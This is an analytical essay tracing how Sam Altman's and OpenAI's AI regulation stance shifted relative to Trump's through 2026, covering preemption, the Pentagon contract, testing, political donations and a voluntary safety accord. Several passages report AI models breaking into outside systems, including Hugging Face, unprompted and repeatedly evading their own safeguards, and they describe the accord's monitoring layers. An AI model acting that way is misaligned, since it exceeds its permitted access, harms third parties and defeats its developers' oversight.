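If Altman's political turn changed his policy positions, they should have held steady until late 2024 and then shifted toward Trump's, even where OpenAI had little to gain. His "disastrous" answer fits this pattern, as does the filing, in which OpenAI emphasized freedom and quoted Trump and Vice President Vance. The SB 1047 letter does not fit, because OpenAI was already opposing state rules on frontier AI while it praised Biden's order. Altman may have begun courting Trump by that August, but a letter citing many Democratic allies would have been a strange way to do it.

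OpenAI also took positions that differed from Trump's after Altman began cooperating with him. In March it asked to keep the three-tier export rule. By the May hearing Trump planned to rescind the rule, though OpenAI may not have known that when it filed. It also asked California to accept a European code while leading Republicans were citing European regulation as an example to avoid.

The second explanation is that OpenAI was already retreating from the 2023 position while Altman still opposed Trump. The main evidence is the SB 1047 letter, which shows that OpenAI opposed state rules on frontier AI before the alliance with Trump. It does not show that Altman had given up on federal licensing, since he could have wanted a federal license and still opposed a state law.

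The letter contains hints of a wider retreat. Kwon's list of federal measures that OpenAI supported did not include licensing. He also argued that regulation would drive talent away, a worry similar to one Altman had dismissed in 2015. The two arguments differ somewhat, though, because companies can leave a state more easily than a country.

If business interest drove both changes, OpenAI should have favored rules that cost it little and opposed those that constrained it, whichever party was in power. Nearly every step from 2024 onward fits this pattern. Preemption would have spared the company compliance costs, the copyright request would have protected its training data, and the Illinois bill would have limited its liability. Other companies' behavior also supports this explanation. Just Security found that submissions to the White House from across industry and other groups converged on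 several themes, including preemption. Microsoft's president opposed pre-approval although he had made no public reversal like Altman's.

This explanation is hard to refute. It can even account for the licensing proposal of 2023, since an established company can afford a license more easily than a start-up can, and offering to accept regulation wins trust. The 2015 essay is the hardest to explain this way, because Altman had no AI company of his own to protect at the time and proposed stricter safeguards than he or OpenAI did later. The essay is therefore the best evidence that he once wanted binding rules for their own sake.

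Business interest therefore explains the most, and the SB 1047 letter shows that OpenAI's preference for federal over state rules did not originate with Trump. The political turn is a more plausible explanation for the change on licensing, which Altman supported in May 2023 and did not defend in May 2025, but OpenAI had already stopped listing licensing among the policies it supported by August 2024. Trump's victory also gave the company a government willing to listen. Lehane told Fox Business in *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan* that the new administration had been "incredibly accessible," and OpenAI used that access to seek relief from state rules nationwide.

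## Where did Altman and Trump agree and differ over AI in 2026?

Altman and Trump agreed on most AI questions until September 2026. The first test of their relationship that year was over immigration. In January, federal agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Renee Good and, later that month, Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse. After Pretti's death, Altman wrote to OpenAI's employees on Slack that Americans have a duty "to push back against overreach." "What's happening with ICE is going too far," he added, referring to Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which carries out deportations.

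Altman did not blame Trump. He called him "a very strong leader" and hoped he would "rise to this moment and unite the country," according to a transcript obtained by The New York Times and cited in *Sam Altman reportedly says ICE 'is going too far'* (Munis, 2026). Altman also told staff that he had spoken to administration officials that Monday, as he had the previous fall. He wanted to persuade Trump not to order a large immigration operation in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based.

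In January 2017, Altman publicly condemned Trump's travel ban within a day and asked chief executives to speak out together. Nine years later, he confined his criticism to an internal message, saying OpenAI would not make "a lot of performative statements now about safety or politics." A private call may achieve more than a public protest, and hundreds of technology workers, several of them at OpenAI, had just signed a petition asking chief executives to call the White House. But the workers also wanted the executives to speak out and cancel contracts with ICE. In 2017, Altman had advised people to decide in advance what they would not accept from Trump, yet his message, as reported, set no condition on OpenAI's cooperation.

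### The Pentagon agreement

A month later OpenAI began working more closely with the administration. Talks on a military contract with its rival Anthropic had collapsed because Anthropic could not get the contract to ban domestic spying and autonomous weapons. Trump then ordered the government to phase out Anthropic's tools within six months. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to stop working with it. On 27 February Altman announced that OpenAI had reached its own agreement, which covers classified systems.

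OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses Trump's name for the Defense Department, lists three things the military may not do with the company's models: conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons, or automate high-stakes decisions such as "social credit" scores. The models run only in the cloud, with safety systems that OpenAI controls, and OpenAI staff with security clearances help oversee their use.

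The contract language OpenAI published is looser than that list. The military may use the system "for all lawful purposes," and the weapons clause applies only where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. OpenAI says the contract locks in the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so the government cannot widen its rights by changing them later. On 2 March, the company announced an added clause that its models "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. It also said Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use its services.

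Critics objected that outsiders could not check these assurances. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not release the contract itself, and that the word "intentionally" leaves room for data on Americans that agencies collect while spying on foreigners. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, did not believe the NSA provision was in the contract. Carson co-founded Public First, a super PAC that Anthropic partly funds, and The Intercept has been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2024, so neither is neutral. Their main objection is still sound, because only the full text could show which promises bind the Pentagon. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* also called the surveillance claim "misleading at best."

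OpenAI disagreed with the administration over Anthropic. It told the government that the company should not be labeled a supply-chain risk and asked it to offer every AI company the same contract terms. Still, OpenAI's deal gave the Pentagon another supplier just as Trump was punishing Anthropic, which had held out. The Intercept contrasted the deal with an October 2016 tweet in which Altman wrote, "My #1 fear w/Trump is war," and reported that the agreement came within hours of the start of a new American war in the Middle East.

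### Voluntary testing, June and July

Altman visited Washington on 3 June, a day after Trump signed his order on voluntary cybersecurity checks. Citing people familiar with Altman's message, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* that he urged Congress to reject proposals requiring developers to get federal approval before a launch. He wanted Congress instead to spend more on testing at the Commerce Department and to hire scientists who understand cyberattacks, biological weapons and national security. His proposal was consistent with his Senate testimony of May 2025 and with Trump's order, since both the proposal and the order would let the government examine a model but not block it. The Revolving Door Project says that OpenAI worked with the White House on the order.

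They differed over who should do the testing. Trump's order put the NSA in charge of evaluating risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026), while OpenAI preferred the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body in the Commerce Department. Officials had 60 days to write classified benchmarks for deciding which models were advanced enough to review. But Claims Journal's *OpenAI CEO to Share Oversight Ideas in Wake of Trump AI Order* (2026), a Bloomberg report, described the choice of reviewing agencies as still open, so OpenAI had a chance to influence it. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, favored CAISI because he thought mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency would not turn into a licensing regime.

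In *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper released that week, OpenAI proposed a national framework based on the frontier safety laws emerging in California, New York and Illinois, with CAISI as the main federal institution. Platformer counts the California law, SB 53, among the bills OpenAI had fought. The company still wanted preemption, but only of state laws covering "the same frontier safety risks," and now with federal rules to replace them. OpenAI also asked CAISI to treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, as an urgent priority, whereas Trump's order was mainly about cyberattacks.

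If Congress did nothing, OpenAI's fallback was for enough states to pass matching laws to create a national standard. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, called this "reverse federalism." In July, Lehane (2026) welcomed the progress of such laws in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, though in March 2025 he had asked the federal government to override state rules on frontier models. Trump had issued his order against state AI laws only months earlier, so OpenAI was moving away from him on this subject.

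Altman also asked to meet Senator Bernie Sanders, and they talked for nearly an hour. Sanders had proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of large AI companies, to be paid into a public fund. Altman told him that 50 percent was too high but that he supported the general idea of public ownership, according to ABC News' *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* (2026). Two days later, Trump told reporters that he liked the idea too, because "it almost becomes a partnership with the American public." The three had not agreed on a percentage, but Altman and Trump were closer to each other on this issue than to House Speaker Mike Johnson, who disliked Sanders's tax.

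In late July, Altman planned to return to brief the administration and lawmakers on an unreleased family of models. According to Constantin's *What OpenAI will show the White House this week* (2026), he meant to push for quick approval of a model that had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. The model had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to, and had repeatedly got around its own safeguards.

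By then the voluntary system was less voluntary than it looked. In June the government had imposed export controls on Anthropic, leading the company to temporarily disable two of its models. OpenAI escaped such measures but made "significant changes at the government's request" before releasing GPT-5.6, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026) reported. Altman had argued against a formal approval process, but his company now faced an informal one with no written rules. The administration was considering an independent regulator that would give companies more certainty.

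### Political money

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC aligned with Trump, according to Federal Election Commission records cited by Reuters in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). That is 25 times what Altman gave to Trump's inauguration fund.

Brockman separately donated $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC network that focuses on AI policy and supports candidates of both parties. He and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among its founding backers. The network started in August 2025 with $100 million and promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China take the lead (Fortune, 2025). Its positions were expected to mostly match those of David Sacks, then the White House official in charge of AI. *What AI companies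 want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the network's aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

The network's largest target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running in a Democratic primary for Congress. AI super PACs on both sides spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, according to Sledge's analysis of campaign records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bores had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, one of the state laws that OpenAI's June paper proposed as a basis for a national framework. So Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was helping to fund a campaign against the sponsor of a law that his company cited as a model. These positions are compatible only if Brockman's politics are separate from the company's policy, and voters had little reason to think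 they were.

Altman said in June that he did not plan to donate to the midterm campaigns. He wanted money out of politics, but he sympathized with people in his industry who donated, because he thought they had to be able to fight back when opponents used money against them (Sina Finance's *OpenAI首席执行官称自己不打算为2026年美国中期选举捐* (2026)). But the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) names him among the companies and individuals who together gave more than $180 million to AI industry super PACs and nonprofit groups before the midterms. The total doesn't show how much Altman gave, or whether he gave it before his June statement.

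By October, Altman was saying that the industry's political spending had failed, according to *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026). Bores lost his primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, used his victory speech to reject both OpenAI and Anthropic and promise to regulate them (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). AI super PACs then largely avoided competitive races in the general election, which received only 5 percent of their direct spending. Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

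### The September split

Around 10 September, OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned. The rules would depend on a model's capabilities and would include testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reports and "pre-deployment evaluation gates," according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. An evaluation gate requires a developer to test a model before releasing it, but not necessarily to get the government's permission. The request therefore fell slightly short of the license that Altman had proposed in 2023, but it went well beyond the optional testing he had defended three months earlier.

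The same week, Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives." Late on Sunday 13 September, Altman joined other industry figures who were calling for slower development. He wrote that OpenAI would welcome a slower pace so that AI's capabilities did not "get ahead of alignment and monitoring" (alignment means getting a model to act as its developers intend). In the same statement, reported in ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026), he supported a federal framework "that sets consistent safety requirements for frontier AI" and said he was excited by ideas such as independent auditors.

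Altman added that companies did not have to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to begin this work. Two days earlier, he had told Vanity Fair that AI companies would need such an exemption to discuss slowing down together. The two statements are consistent if each company can improve its own safety measures now but needs the exemption to coordinate with competitors.

Trump took a different view that weekend. On Sunday he told reporters that he would not downplay the risks, but that AI would do "more good than bad" and that "whoever wins AI wins." On Monday he posted that AI needed no control or guardrails except "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." He also wrote that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers pleased only China. He was answering critics of AI in general and did not mention Altman in the quoted passages, but they leave no room for the federal framework Altman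 had endorsed the night before.

Trump's position has some merit. A president can restrain an AI company without a new law, as the export controls on Anthropic showed in June, and can act faster than Congress. But under this approach companies cannot know the rules in advance, and the protection lasts only as long as a capable president wants to provide it. Altman wanted requirements that would apply consistently to every frontier developer, whoever was in office.

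Vice President JD Vance raised a different objection. He said the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to "regulate smartly," but he felt "a little bit weird" about so many companies begging the government to regulate them, which seemed to him "a little bit of a Trojan horse." OpenAI's record gives some grounds for suspicion, because the company had been trying for years to replace state rules with federal ones that suited it better. A federal law can also burden small competitors more than large companies.

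The next day, 15 September, Lehane endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would make the largest AI companies submit their models to independent audits. Because it targets the largest companies, the bill is hard to describe as a trap for small competitors. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* called this the company's first support for a federal mandate of that kind. OpenAI could still oppose the rest of the bill.

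Altman and Trump also spoke differently about China. Trump described AI as a contest that one country would win. By September, Altman thought the United States and China could agree on shared safety standards, with a way for each to check that the other complied. Both men still wanted the United States to lead, and Altman had earlier cited competition with China to support OpenAI's own requests.

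### The White House accord

On 29 September, two weeks after rejecting any guardrail on AI other than himself, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of six companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Brockman for OpenAI. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Altman spent part of that day presenting new products at OpenAI's developer conference.

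Companies that train and release frontier models agreed to set up four layers of control and audit, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as follows:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and after release, including any risk that it could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. They should also keep models from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways.
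2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The government has no part in any of the four layers. The accord creates no legal requirement, although its text says it may eventually make sense to make the measures law. Trump called the accord "morally binding," compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Sacks treated the matter as settled, saying the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, but Amodei called the accord only "a start."

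The accord gave Altman part of what he had asked for, since it includes independent auditors and addresses the break-ins that OpenAI and other companies had reported. It did not give him consistent federal requirements, because it applies only to developers that signed it, and they face no legal penalty for ignoring an auditor. Trump said he was also considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but he did not name any members.

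Altman called the Trump AI accord "a good start" and "much better than nothing" in a Vanity Fair interview on 2 October, described in *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start* (Stan, 2026). He was responding to his interviewer, Mark Guiducci, who said the accord let companies regulate themselves, although Altman had said that governments needed to step up. Altman conceded that in some sense the accord "has no real power," but he expected social pressure to give it some force, because people would point to it when a company fell short.

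OpenAI's conduct in those weeks supports both Altman's hope and Guiducci's objection. Altman told the magazine that the company had recently paused a training run to make more progress on alignment and monitoring, and it had also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. No federal law required either step. But on the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord would require a board committee to make sure that a company dealt with such warnings, but nobody outside the company could force the board to do so. Altman did not think the accord would be enough, saying, "I remain of the belief that we are going to need more over time."
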